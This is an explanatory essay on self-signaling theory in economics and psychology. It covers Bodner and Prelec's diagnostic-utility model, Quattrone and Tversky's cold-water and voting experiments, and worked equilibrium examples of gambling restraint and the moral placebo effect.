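# Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Agents Unsure of Their Own Goals

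## What is self-signaling, and how can an agent be unsure of its own goals?

An agent self-signals when it chooses an act partly for the evidence it will gain about itself. For example, a runner wakes to heavy rain, thinks about going back to bed, and goes jogging anyway. She comes home pleased because she takes the run as proof of willpower. If the prospect of that proof helped get her out the door, she was self-signaling. Apart from a little exercise, the run only gave her welcome evidence of whatever willpower she already had, without adding to it.

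Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, at MIT's Sloan School of Management, built an economic model of this motive in the mid-1990s. About a decade earlier, an experiment had found that people changed how long they would endure cold water when they believed their endurance was a sign of a good or bad heart. Prelec and Bodner (2003) list everyday cases in *Self-signaling and self-control*. People give to charity as evidence that they care about the cause, and they avoid a drink before noon because it would be evidence of a drinking problem. Most such acts have ordinary effects too (jogging does make a person slightly fitter), and the claim is only that these effects are too small to explain the whole motive. A small act can also be as informative as a large one. Someone who takes one dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had taken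 the whole plate.

### What the runner wants

The runner's willpower is her type, or disposition, usually written θ. In economics, an agent is anything that makes choices, and its type is a hidden trait, taste or goal that shapes those choices and that the agent cannot observe directly. The runner's self-image is the set of probabilities she assigns to her possible types. If she thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed or weak-willed, her self-image assigns each type a probability of one half.

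Outcome utility is the value of what an act causes, which for the runner includes wet socks, an hour of lost sleep and exercise. Prelec and Bodner define it as what the outcome would be worth to the person if she had no choice in the matter. It depends on the person's type. In their example, a tax that goes to charity pains a generous person less than a selfish one. If all types of runner disliked rain equally and valued exercise equally, they would have no reason to behave differently, and nobody could learn anything about a runner's type from a run.

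Meta-utility, V(θ), is how much the agent would like to turn out to be type θ. It is like the pleasure or pain of learning one's type from an infallible psychological test. It can conflict with outcome utility, as when the type who would most enjoy the drink before noon is the type the man would least like to be. Averaging meta-utility over the self-image gives something close to what people call self-esteem. Diagnostic utility, the value of what an act reveals about the agent's type, is the change in that average when the act changes the self-image.

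A person can care what type she is because of the trait itself or because of what the trait leads to. Prelec and Bodner illustrate the difference with two men, Tom and Harry, who are each tempted by a casual affair. Tom does not want to be the kind of person who has that appetite, whether or not he ever acts on it, so his self-signaling is intrinsic. Harry doesn't mind the appetite itself, but he minds that it predicts how often he will have affairs in future, so his self-signaling is instrumental. Many real cases mix the two. A student may value perseverance for its own sake and also for the career she expects it to bring. Prelec and Bodner also describe a "magical" variety, which they then set aside. Their example is a voter who takes her own trip to the polls as a sign that like-minded people are voting too, and who half feels that she is making them do it.

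### Sender and receiver in one head

Economists already used signaling games to model acts that convey information. In these games, a sender has a type that the receiver cannot see. The receiver infers the type from the sender's act and responds in a way that affects the sender. In the standard example, Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of education, the sender is a worker and the receiver is an employer.

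Suppose that half of all workers are able and worth 10 to an employer, and the other half are worth nothing. Schooling teaches them nothing useful, but each year costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2, because the less able worker finds it harder. Employers pay 10 to anyone with at least seven years of schooling and 0 to everyone else. An able worker enrolls, because seven years cost 7 and bring a wage of 10, while a less able worker stays away, because the same years would cost 14. Any requirement between five and ten years sorts the workers like this. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently, so their actions reveal their type. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing course alone, and the receiver's conclusions match how the senders behave. The same workers and employers can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in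 which all types act alike and their actions reveal nothing. Employers then draw no conclusion from schooling and pay everyone 5, the average worker's worth, so nobody enrolls.

In self-signaling, the same person sends and receives the signal. The economist George Loewenstein uses the example of giving to a beggar. A generous person would give and a selfish one would not, so giving can show other people that the giver is generous. But people often lack information about themselves too, so giving can also signal generosity to the giver herself. In *George Loewenstein Recommends "Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making"*, Loewenstein (2019) calls this lack of self-knowledge the theory's fundamental psychological assumption.

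Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the division of labor more exactly. One mechanism selects the action, and another draws inferences from it and produces the feelings that go with them. The second mechanism is like the employer in Spence's game, except that it responds with pride or shame instead of wages. They also list three conditions a trait must meet for self-signaling to occur: it must matter to the person, be inaccessible to introspection, and be something actions can reveal. Eye color fails the last condition because no choice depends on it. Some economists instead divide the person across time, so that a later self remembers what an earlier self did but has forgotten why. Forgetting then makes the person rely on past actions to learn about themselves, as failed introspection does in Bodner and Prelec's account.

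Long before work on self-signaling, Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception proposed that people infer their own attitudes from their behavior much as an outside observer would, whether or not they chose the behavior for that purpose. A man who notices that he always chooses brown bread concludes that he must like it. In self-signaling, the chooser also anticipates the inference and wants it to be favorable.

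Prelec and Bodner trace the idea back further, to the theory of emotion that William James and the Danish physician Carl Lange developed separately in the 1880s. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), James argued that we feel "afraid because we tremble", whereas common sense holds that we meet a bear, feel frightened and then run. Prelec and Bodner present this as a theory that people infer their emotions from observing their own behavior, but James did not think inference was involved. He held that the emotion is the feeling of the bodily changes, and argued that rage without the flushed face and heaving chest would be only a cold judgment. Bem and the self-signaling theorists share his order of events, in which behavior comes first and self-knowledge follows.

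### What a correct reasoner can expect to learn

Bayes' rule determines how far one wet morning should move the runner's opinion of herself. The new probability of a type is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely that type was to do what she has just done. Suppose she starts at even odds, and a strong-willed runner goes out on nine rainy days in ten, while a weak-willed one goes out on three in ten. Going out raises her probability of being strong-willed from 0.5 to 0.75, and staying in lowers it to 0.125.

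The fall is larger than the rise, and this is no accident of the numbers. Before she decides, an observer with the same information would put the chance of a run at 0.6 and the chance of a morning in bed at 0.4. Weight the two later beliefs by those chances and the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, exactly where she began. For a correct reasoner, the average of the possible later beliefs always equals the present belief. The proof takes one line. Multiplying the belief after each act x by the probability of that act gives the probability of type and act together, and summing over all the acts gives back the probability of the type:

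$$\sum_x p(\theta \mid x)\,p(x) = \sum_x p(\theta, x) = p(\theta).$$

In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) describe an analyst who wonders whether a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some other, unknown rate. After five successes in a row, she thinks there is a 0.84 probability that the rate is not one half. A sixth success, which she considers about 80 percent likely, would raise that probability to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, the two possible new probabilities average 0.84, the same as her current one. The average would also be 0.84 across the possible results of the next hundred observations. Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. On the AI Alignment Forum, Vladimir_Nesov, Ruby and colleagues name the property in their title, *Conservation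 of Expected Evidence*.

This is awkward for self-signaling. Suppose the runner's meta-utility is 10 if she is strong-willed and 0 if she is weak-willed, so that her self-esteem starts at 5. A run adds 2.5 and a morning in bed takes away 3.75. She runs with probability 0.6 and stays in bed with probability 0.4, so the expected change is zero. A reasoner who interprets her own acts correctly therefore cannot raise her self-esteem on average, and Prelec and Bodner accept this conclusion for the fully self-aware version of their agent. The runner still has a motive to run, because when she is deciding on a rainy morning, her self-esteem will be 6.25 higher if she goes out than if she stays in.

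The averaging also holds only for someone who does not know the type. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if we fix the true state and average over the evidence it produces, the expected probability of the truth is never lower than the prior. A strong-willed runner will, on average, come to assign a probability of about 0.69 to being strong-willed. A weak-willed runner will, on average, move just as far toward believing she is weak-willed. These two shifts cancel only for someone who does not know which type of runner she is.

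### Four ways of not knowing one's goals

All this assumes that a person can be unaware of something that steers her own choices. Prelec and Bodner admit that this sounds paradoxical, and respond by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. The type is built into the machinery that makes the decision, but conscious reflection has no access to it. As they put it, "The 'gut' knows." Willpower and altruism affect a choice as it is made, and a person cannot work out their strength beforehand by imagining the situation. For example, someone may expect to speak up at a meeting and then sit silent. Psychologists have also gathered considerable evidence that people piece together explanations of their own conduct while feeling that they know the reasons directly.

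This is what Bodner and Prelec mean by "unsure of one's goals." Formally, their agent is unsure of her own utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes for her. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec later extend the idea to hidden beliefs, as with a husband who has noticed awkward evidence about his wife and does not know what he really thinks of it. But people use the same words for at least three other conditions, and self-signaling does not automatically apply to them.

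An agent may be unsure of its goal because it is still learning it. Suppose a new assistant wants to do whatever her employer would like, but does not yet know his tastes. She books him a window seat because she thinks it 70 percent likely that he prefers one. Her choice teaches her nothing about his tastes, since she based it on an estimate she already knew, but his reaction does. She might be tempted to avoid asking him when the answer could be inconvenient, but that would not be self-signaling, because the evidence she is avoiding would come from him and not from her own act.

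An agent may also be unsure what it ought to value. Someone who wonders whether animal suffering counts as much as human suffering may already know how she feels about it. If she orders steak, she learns what she does care about, but little about what she ought to care about. The exception is someone who treats her inclinations as evidence of what is right, which would give her a reason to want them to look good.

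Goals can also drift. A twenty-year-old radical may know exactly what he wants and doubt only that he will still want it at fifty. An act today can change his later goals by forming a habit, and acting for that reason is ordinary prudence, because the act causes what he hopes for. Prelec and Bodner exclude this by assuming that Tom and Harry both believe their appetites are fixed and that self-control does not grow with practice. The runner's case is probably a less pure example of self-signaling than theirs, since going out in the rain today may well make it easier tomorrow.

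### Why is it still news?

Suppose the runner's type is hidden and fixed, and she knows she likes good news about it. She goes out in the rain partly to learn that she is strong-willed. But a weak-willed runner who wanted the same reassurance might have gone out too, so it is unclear why the run should still tell her anything about her will. Philosophers had raised this objection before Bodner and Prelec wrote. Prelec and Bodner first reply that, "whatever its logical status", people do behave this way.

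Suppose the wish for reassurance gets the strong-willed runner out on every rainy day and the weak-willed runner out on seven days in ten. For a runner who allows for this, a run puts her probability of being strong-willed at 0.59 instead of 0.75. Only the weak-willed now stay in, so staying in puts it at zero. Both probabilities are lower than before, but the gap between them, which influences her decision to run, has hardly shrunk. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec make the general point that discounting for the motive affects good and bad signs unequally, so a person may barely believe a flattering sign and still find an unflattering one entirely credible.

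A runner who overlooks her own motive finds it easier to believe she is strong-willed. She still puts the probability at 0.75 after each run and 0.125 after each morning in bed, although she now runs far more often than those figures assume. Her average belief rises to about 0.66, when the correct average is still one half.

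## Will people bear a cost for good news they cannot cause?

The runner's motive is hard to isolate, because a run also makes her fitter and the neighbors may see her. The Calvinists of the Reformation had far more at stake, and they believed that God had decided at their birth whether to save them, so good works could not earn them a place in heaven. They did good works anyway, as a sign that God had chosen them. Stanford University News Service reported that the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy discussed this example, which he took from the sociologist Max Weber, at a Stanford colloquium on self-deception. It also reported that the psychologists Amos Tversky and George Quattrone had argued in 1985 that a Calvinist might have even more reason to behave well than a Catholic. A Catholic is judged on the total of good and bad deeds and can always confess, whereas a single sin could be enough evidence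 that a Calvinist is damned, much as one stolen dollar is enough to identify a thief.

A devout community also tends to reward virtue and punish vice, so its good behavior cannot show how much its members did for reassurance alone. A clearer test needs an unpleasant act that people take as a sign of something important but have few other reasons to do. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) describes two such experiments, one with cold water and one with an imaginary election.

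### An arm in cold water

The thirty-eight undergraduates in the first experiment believed that the researchers were studying how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate after exercise. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that holding the sessions at a medical facility made this unusual story easier to believe. Each student put a forearm into a chest of circulating cold water and kept it there until the pain became intolerable. The students had not yet been told that tolerance was a sign of anything, so this first trial gave a baseline.

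The students then heard a false medical claim, that people are born with one of two types of heart. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a summary by anonymous graduate students, describes Type 1 as bringing more illness and an earlier death than Type 2. Charts showed how long people with each type tended to live. Doctors could supposedly detect the type from how exercise changed a person's tolerance for cold. Half of the students heard that people with the healthy type can stand more cold after exercise, and the other half heard that they can stand less. Everyone pedaled an exercise bike for a minute and then put an arm back in the water.

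Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had just learned to associate with a long life, so they held out longer than before if endurance was the good sign and gave up sooner if it was the bad one. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the students as in effect "cheating on their own diagnosis."

The students had no reason to think their behavior in the water would help their hearts. In the story they heard, the heart affected both tolerance and length of life, but tolerance affected neither the heart nor length of life. The philosopher Kent Bach gave the Stanford colloquium a real example with the same structure. Researchers had recently reported that balding men had more heart disease, and one theory traced both conditions to male hormones. Bach suggested that some men who had never minded being bald might now start using Rogaine, a treatment for hair loss. If the theory is right,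 new hair would hide the sign without changing the hormones.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec fit the experiment to their self-signaling model by treating sensitivity to cold as the hidden type, θ, although a heart is not a taste or a goal. Sensitivity affects a student's choice because it determines how unpleasant each further second will be, and that unpleasantness is the outcome utility. The meta-utility, V(θ), is the relief or anxiety the student would feel on learning how sensitive she is, now that she connects sensitivity with her heart.

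Only half of the students had to endure more pain to get good news. The other half got it by taking their arms out early, which spared them some discomfort. But in both groups, students who believed the story and shifted their tolerance gave up a chance to learn something important about their health, because the shift made the test worthless. The loss may have seemed small, since they could do nothing about an inborn condition, but people who wanted only the truth would not have changed their tolerance.

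After the second trial, most of the students denied that they had consciously tried to change their time. The few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. Their lower confidence was reasonable, because someone who knows she forced herself to hold on can attribute the extra seconds to effort rather than a healthy heart. Tversky told the colloquium that denying the attempt to oneself is "an essential step to making the inference that you are in better health." But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students sorted themselves into the two groups. Someone who doubted the story about hearts from the beginning may have found it easier to admit that she had tried. Philosophers also dispute whether the students who denied trying knew, at some level, that this was false.

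### Other explanations for the shift

Students might last longer on a second trial because exercise dulls pain, because the first trial eased their fear, or because they want to look tough. Hearing that the test concerns their hearts might also make them take it more seriously and try harder to find their real limit. All of these effects would push both groups toward longer times. Quattrone and Tversky could set them aside because the students who had heard that low tolerance was healthy had shorter times. A general tendency to tire or lose patience would shorten both groups' times, so it cannot explain the students who held out longer.

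Giving the two groups opposite instructions does not rule out the possibility that students wanted to look healthy to the experimenter. In both groups the healthy direction was also the flattering one, so a student with that motive would have shifted as Quattrone and Tversky predicted. The cover story makes this explanation less likely, since the students thought the researchers were interested in heart rate. But the same researchers had just explained what tolerance meant, and someone had to measure how long each arm stayed in the water. The students' denials are not decisive either, because a student who had knowingly performed for the experimenter would have reason to deny it and to say that she trusted the flattering result. A stronger test would let students time themselves in private and keep the results to themselves.

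Quattrone and Tversky's results therefore show that people will change their behavior to produce a good sign, but they leave some doubt about whether the sign was meant for themselves or for others. The same student may have had both motives, just as a person who gives to a beggar may want to appear generous both to onlookers and to herself.

The students may instead have mistaken a sign for a cause. Wikisum interprets the experiment this way, concluding that people behave, perhaps subconsciously, as if they could change their heart type. A student who believed she could change hers would be trying to improve her health rather than to get good news.

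The students' own reports count against this reading. Someone who takes up swimming for her heart does not think the benefit disappears because she swam on purpose. If the students had thought of cold water in the same way, they would have had no reason to hide their effort from themselves, and those who admitted to it should have been as confident as the rest. They were less confident, which makes sense if they saw their time in the water as evidence and knew they had tampered with it. Because so few students admitted to it, this only modestly supports Quattrone and Tversky's interpretation. It is also harder to rule out a vaguer form of the mistake, since people can know that their heart type is inborn and still feel, while the arm is in the water, that something depends on holding out.

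The story about hearts may also have changed how much the water hurt. Most young people probably assume that they are healthy. A student who assumed this, and who heard that healthy people can stand more cold after exercise, would expect the second trial to hurt less. Such expectations can change how much pain people feel, as when a dummy pill brings relief. She would then stay in longer because the extra seconds hurt less, without wanting any news about her heart or enduring more pain to get it. By the same reasoning, students who expected the water to hurt more would come out sooner.

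A student's time in the water cannot separate these possibilities. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) describes the trial as ending when the student rated the pain "intolerable." The time therefore depended on how much the cold hurt, how much pain the student was willing to bear, and when she was ready to call it intolerable. Mele reports that Quattrone and Tversky thought the nature of pain had made self-deception easier. Most people believe they cannot control their pain threshold, so a student who lasted longer could tell herself she had not done it on purpose. Uncertainty about whether a longer time came from effort or a higher pain threshold may have helped the students overlook their effort, and it also makes that effort hard for others to measure.

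The sample was small, with about nineteen students in each group, which makes the size of the effect more uncertain than its existence. If 70 percent of a random sample of 38 people do something, the share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 85 percent. Small experiments that get published also tend to exaggerate effects, because a modest effect often doesn't show up clearly enough to be published. The students also all attended one selective university, so the result is weak evidence of how common the behavior is among people in general.

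### Later experiments with other signs

The objection about pain is much weaker if the same pattern appears in a painless task. *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) reports one experiment with pain and one without. In the first, women believed that their pain tolerance indicated the future quality of their skin. They changed their tolerance in the favorable direction, but their judgments of their own effort went in the opposite direction. In the second, participants searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance indicated self-control. They too improved the evidence and denied the effort it had taken. Expecting to feel less pain might explain the first result, but it has no obvious bearing on a search for pictures.

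*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments in which participants were told to track a dot as fast as they could. Some believed that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Giving the same behavior opposite meanings is also the most useful feature of the cold-water design, because a general wish to perform well would make both groups faster. Some participants received precise values for their performance, and others only vague descriptions. Participants' speed shifted in the self-serving direction only when the feedback was vague.

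This result fits poorly with the idea that participants are just trying to impress the experimenter, because they would want to appear intelligent whether the feedback came in words or in numbers. Precise feedback does, however, make it harder for participants to ignore the effect of their own effort. The result therefore fits better with people trying to convince themselves, though it isn't decisive, since participants may also worry that exact numbers would expose them to the researcher. It also suggests that people may produce good news for themselves mainly when they can overlook having produced it. With cold water, this is easy to overlook because nobody knows exactly when a pain becomes intolerable.

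Mijović-Prelec and Prelec list other studies with similar results. People adjust their answers to personality questionnaires to get a profile associated with a good outcome, and they change how they solve problems for the same reason. Ticking a different box takes very little effort, however, so the questionnaire studies show that people like to produce good signs but not how much they would give up to do so.

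These are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different materials. They make it less likely that the original result came from some peculiarity of cold water or of the story about hearts. None of them repeated the original procedure with a new and larger group of students, which would be necessary to find out whether the effect is as strong as it first appeared.

### The voter's illusion

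Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment applied the idea to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide a large election, and voting takes time and effort, so political scientists have long had trouble explaining why people who care only about the result vote. Quattrone and Tversky suspected that a voter treats her own decision as a sign of what similar people will do. If she votes, she expects others like her to vote too, and thinks her side is more likely to win. They called this the voter's illusion.

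In one experiment, 315 undergraduates imagined that they supported Party A in an election. According to Wikisum, the imaginary country had two parties with four million supporters each, and another four million voters who belonged to neither. Each student then read one of two theories about what would decide the election.

In one version, analysts agreed that non-aligned voters would decide the election but disagreed about which way they would go. Supporters of the two parties would turn out at equal rates and cancel each other out. In the other version, the non-aligned voters would split evenly, and the party that brought more of its own supporters to the polls would win. In both versions, a student who voted would add one vote to Party A's total.

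The difference lies in what she can infer from her decision. Suppose that deciding to vote makes her raise her estimate of turnout among Party A's supporters by one percentage point, or 40,000 people. If the parties' supporters decide the election, she now has reason to expect 40,000 more votes for her side, and her own vote seems to matter a great deal. If the non-aligned voters decide it, the inference is useless to her, because she must expect Party B's supporters to turn out at the higher rate too, and her decision is no evidence of what the non-aligned voters will do.

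More students said they would vote when they had read the theory that the turnout of party supporters would decide the election. They were also more likely to think that their decision would affect whether other supporters of Party A voted. Quattrone and Tversky predicted both results, although neither theory gave a student any way to influence the other supporters, who would never learn whether she had voted.

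If the students in the voting experiment really believed that their own vote would bring out other voters, they were mistaken about causes, but voting made sense given that belief. The students who held their arms in cold water seem to have avoided this mistake, at least to the extent that those who admitted trying lost confidence in the result. The two experiments may therefore have captured different things, a wish for good news in the cold-water experiment and a confusion about influence in the voting experiment. The students in the voting experiment may also have had no definite belief about influence until they were asked, and then given the answer that best justified their intention to vote. Some decision theorists would say that a person who votes because it is good evidence about others is under no illusion, and they defend the same kind of reasoning in a thought experiment called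 Newcomb's problem.

The theory about party supporters may also have encouraged voting by presenting the election as a contest of effort between two teams. A student who reads that her side will win only if its supporters turn up may feel she would be letting them down by staying at home. This is a familiar motive of fairness, and it does not require her to think her vote is a sign of anything. Quattrone and Tversky's question about the influence of one's own vote counts somewhat against this explanation, but a student could have had both motives.

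The experiment is also less relevant to self-signaling than the one with cold water. The good news concerns other people's behavior, so the student's opinion of herself need not change. This is the "magical" variety that Prelec and Bodner set aside. Nor did anyone have to bear a cost, since the students only said whether they would vote in an imaginary country and did not have to stand in line to do it. Wikisum fairly complains that the survey was hypothetical and that people may not act as they say they would. In the first experiment, the students who had heard that endurance was the healthy sign could get their good news only by keeping an arm in painfully cold water for longer.

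## How does a self-signaling agent choose?

Each student in the cold-water experiment had to decide how much pain she would bear for good news about her heart. Bodner and Prelec's model turns that kind of decision into a sum. An agent of type θ gives every available act x a total utility,

$$U(x,\theta) = u(x,\theta) + \lambda \sum_{\theta'} p(\theta' \mid x)\,V(\theta'),$$

and chooses the act with the highest total. The first term, u(x,θ), is outcome utility. In the second, V(θ′) is the meta-utility of being type θ′, and p(θ′|x) is the probability she will give that type after seeing herself do x. The number λ is the weight of diagnostic utility. If λ is zero, she is the ordinary agent of economics textbooks, who cares only about outcomes.

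Strictly, the formula should also subtract the self-esteem she had before acting. In *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, Prelec (2011) drops that term because it is the same whatever she does, so it cannot affect her choice.

In the formula, θ is her actual type, which affects only the first term, through the "gut," while the θ′ in the sum runs over all the types she thinks she might be. She draws her inference from the act alone, so two people with the same self-image who do the same thing learn the same thing about themselves, even if one is generous and the other is not. They differ only in how much they like or dislike the act itself, and only that difference allows an act to distinguish them, as with schooling in Spence's example.

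Prelec's example is a man who has given up smoking and craves a single cigarette. It adapts a story by John Monterosso and George Ainslie, in which an angel whispers to a smoker either that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow or that she will never smoke again. In Prelec's version, the hand that might reach for the cigarette has heard the whisper, but the conscious mind has not. Learning that he will never smoke again would be worth 2 to the man. The cigarette is worth 1 if he will never smoke again and 3 if he will smoke forever, perhaps because resignation strengthens the craving.

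One cigarette does almost nothing to a man's lungs, but suppose that smoking it would prove he has the bad future over the next thirty years, and abstaining would prove he has the good one. A man with the good future then abstains, because 2 is more than 1, and a man with the bad future smokes, because 3 is more than 2.

### Where an act gets its meaning

The smoker's calculation depends on what he thinks smoking a cigarette shows about him, which the formula does not specify. Bodner and Prelec consider three ways to define p(θ′|x), which they call exogenous, face-value and true interpretations.

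An exogenous interpretation comes from outside the model. Quattrone and Tversky's students got theirs from a false medical lecture, and a Calvinist might get his from a preacher. The agent treats each act as if it came with a fixed bonus or penalty, and adds that to the outcome utility. This model is easy to work with, but nothing ties the interpretation to how people of each type behave. It also gives the theorist too much freedom, because bonuses picked after the fact can explain any choice.

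Face-value and true interpretations avoid this by deriving the meaning of an act from the preferences and beliefs already in the model. An agent who takes her acts at face value assumes that she chose them for their outcomes alone. After act x, she considers a type possible only if that type could not have got more outcome utility from some other act y:

$$p(\theta \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; u(x,\theta) \ge u(y,\theta) \text{ for every } y.$$

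Under a true interpretation, U replaces u in this condition. The agent asks which types would have done x given everything they wanted, including good news about themselves.

Prelec and Bodner illustrate the difference with a donation of 25 cents. At face value, the donation shows some concern for the poor, because a person with none would have kept the quarter. But if giving a quarter were enough to convince people that they are altruists, almost anyone would find it worth giving, including people with no concern for the poor. Under a true interpretation, the donation therefore doesn't show such concern.

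True interpretations are circular. To know what the quarter shows, the donor has to know which types would give it. That depends on how much good news giving would bring them, which depends on what the quarter shows. Bodner and Prelec resolve this by looking for an equilibrium, as in Spence's example. One can guess a pair of rules, one for the act that each type chooses and one for the belief that follows each act, and then check whether the two are consistent. The smoker's pair passes this test. If only men with the bad future smoke, a cigarette proves the bad future, and given that belief, only those men smoke.

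A further problem is that Bayes' rule cannot be applied to acts that no type chooses, because they have probability zero, yet the agent's behavior still depends on what she would conclude if she took one. Prelec borrows the D1 criterion from the economists In-Koo Cho and Joel Sobel. Under this rule, the agent attributes an unexpected act to the type for which it would be the smallest mistake. If every type abstains from gambling, for example, she would take placing a bet as a sign that she badly wants to gamble.

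Even with this rule, there can be more than one equilibrium. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar model with two types and finds that this can happen when even the good type would prefer not to do the good act if image didn't matter. Prelec's smoker is such a case, since he would enjoy the cigarette whatever his future. Suppose he would smoke this cigarette whichever future he has, and he is 60 percent confident that he will never smoke again. He then learns nothing about his future from smoking it, so his hopes are still worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With the good future, he gets 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 from smoking and at most 2 from abstaining, so he smokes. With the bad future, he gets 4.2 from smoking, so he smokes then too.

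Prelec writes that an analyst could "state with confidence" that the man will smoke only if he is going to smoke forever. With these numbers, that follows only if he starts less than 50 percent confident of the good future, or if he holds the stricter view of what a cigarette means. Bénabou and colleagues assume that agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for both types, which here is the one where he smokes. This result is plausible, since many former smokers treat a cigar at a wedding as something anyone would accept and feel no worse about themselves for smoking it.

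### Why nobody gambles a little

Bodner and Prelec apply true interpretations to an example with three types of people who choose how much to gamble. Following their natural tastes, one type abstains, one gambles moderately and one gambles heavily. People would most like to be the first type and least like to be the last. If diagnostic utility is weak, all three types follow their natural tastes. If it is stronger, the moderate gambler also abstains and only the heavy gambler still bets. If it dominates, nobody gambles.

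For example, suppose the agent initially thinks the three types are equally likely, and their outcome utilities and meta-utilities are as follows.

| Type | No bets | Small bets | Large bets | Meta-utility of being this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstainer | 0 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Moderate gambler | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heavy gambler | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

When λ is 0.5, a moderate gambler gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from small bets. Abstaining to pass for a natural abstainer would give him only 0.5 × 2 = 1, so he keeps betting. A heavy gambler keeps making large bets for the same reason, so each gambler's behavior reveals his type.

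When λ is 2.5, the moderate gambler prefers to abstain. Both he and the natural abstainer now abstain, so abstaining shows only that he is one of these two better types, which is worth 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. Small bets would give him 3.5, even if he still took them as a sign that he is a moderate gambler. The heavy gambler gets 4 from large bets, slightly more than from abstaining, so he keeps making them.

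With λ at 5, the heavy gambler abstains too. Since everyone now abstains, abstaining doesn't change the self-image, which keeps its average meta-utility of 1. That is worth 5 to him, while large bets are still worth 4.

Small bets disappear first because no interpretation of them is stable. With λ at 2.5 again, if a small bet still marked someone as a moderate gambler, a heavy gambler would get 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 from small bets, more than he gets from large ones, so he would cut down. But small bets would then mark someone as a heavy gambler trying to think of himself as moderate, so he would get only 2 from them and go back to large bets. In equilibrium nobody makes small bets, and under the D1 criterion anyone who did would conclude that he was a heavy gambler. A person with moderate tastes therefore has to either abstain completely or see himself as a heavy gambler.

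Once every type abstains, abstaining amounts to a rule, and an agent learns nothing about his type by following it. The heavy gambler could go his whole life without betting and have no more reason to think himself a natural abstainer than when he began, but a single bet would convince him that he was a heavy gambler. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, in which washing never guarantees that the hands are clean but failing to wash confirms that they are dirty. In *Identity as Self-Image*, a survey of the economic research, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) add the example of a miser who fears that he is really a spendthrift.

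Weber had noticed something similar among Protestants, and thought it no accident that some of them were given names like "Methodists" and "Precisians." Prelec explains that as people's conduct becomes more regular, lapses become easier to spot, which gives them a reason to make their conduct more regular still.

The steps in the gambling case depend on there being only three sizes of bet. With λ at 0.5, the moderate gambler behaves naturally because the only act that would look better is not gambling at all, which would lose him a full unit of enjoyment. If he could bet any amount, he could bet a dollar less than his favorite stake and lose almost no enjoyment, because enjoyment changes very little near the amount he likes best. If types also vary smoothly, so that a slightly smaller stake indicates a slightly better type, betting a dollar less gives him good news about himself. Even a weak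 wish for good news then makes every type bet less than he would like, except the worst type, who can't be mistaken for anyone worse.

In that smooth case, people still learn exactly what type they are. Everyone cuts back, but the better types still bet less than the worse ones, so a correct reasoner can infer the type from the stake. This is no longer possible near zero, where nobody can cut back any further and several types don't gamble at all. Nobody places very small bets either, because a person who would otherwise place one does better to abstain and get credit for the average type among all the abstainers.

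Prelec and Bodner describe the general tendency as an escalation of virtue. Worse types copy the behavior of better ones, and the better ones then have to do more to distinguish themselves, until they reach a limit such as never gambling. Whether people reach that limit gradually or in jumps depends on how finely their actions can vary.

### The moral placebo effect

A case with two types shows how the agent's opinion of herself affects her choices. Suppose restraint gives a good type +1 and a bad type −3, while indulging gives both 0. Being sure that she is good is worth λ to the agent, and being sure that she is bad is worth 0. She starts out believing with probability p that she is good.

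Under true interpretations, the good type always shows restraint, because she likes it and it cannot count against her. The bad type would get λ − 3 from restraint if it proved she was good, and 0 from indulging. So if λ is at most 3, she indulges and the types separate.

Now suppose both types show restraint. Restraint then leaves the agent's belief at p, which is worth λp to her. By the D1 criterion, she would conclude from an unexpected indulgence that she was bad. The bad type is therefore willing to show restraint if λp − 3 is at least 0, so both types show restraint when λp is at least 3.

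There is a gap between these two conditions, where λ is more than 3 but λp is less than 3. If the bad type always indulged, restraint would be proof of goodness and she would want to copy it. If she always showed restraint, it would prove too little to be worth copying. In equilibrium she therefore shows restraint only some of the time, just often enough that restraint is worth exactly what it costs her. That happens when restraint leaves her believing that she is good with probability 3/λ. If q is how often the bad type shows restraint, Bayes' rule gives

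$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}=\frac{3}{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p(\lambda-3)}{3(1-p)}.$$

The strength of a temptation varies a little from day to day, so she could hold out on the few days when it is weakest instead of tossing a coin each time.

At λ = 4 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 ÷ 2.7, so the bad type shows restraint about 3.7 percent of the time. At p = 0.5 she shows restraint one time in three, and from p = 0.75 upward she always does. These differences come only from her opinion of herself, since her tastes and her wish to be good are the same in every case.

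Convincing a bad type that she is probably good makes her behave better, though she remains just as bad. Bodner and Prelec call this the moral placebo effect. It occurs because a lapse would destroy her good self-image. At p = 0.9, that self-image is worth 3.6, more than the 3 she gives up by restraining herself. At p = 0.1, it is worth only 0.4, so she has too little to lose to restrain herself.

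The effect occurs only in a middle range of λ. At λ = 2, the bad type indulges no matter how good she thinks she is. At λ = 40, she always shows restraint, even at p = 0.1, because a self-image worth 4 is valuable enough to protect.

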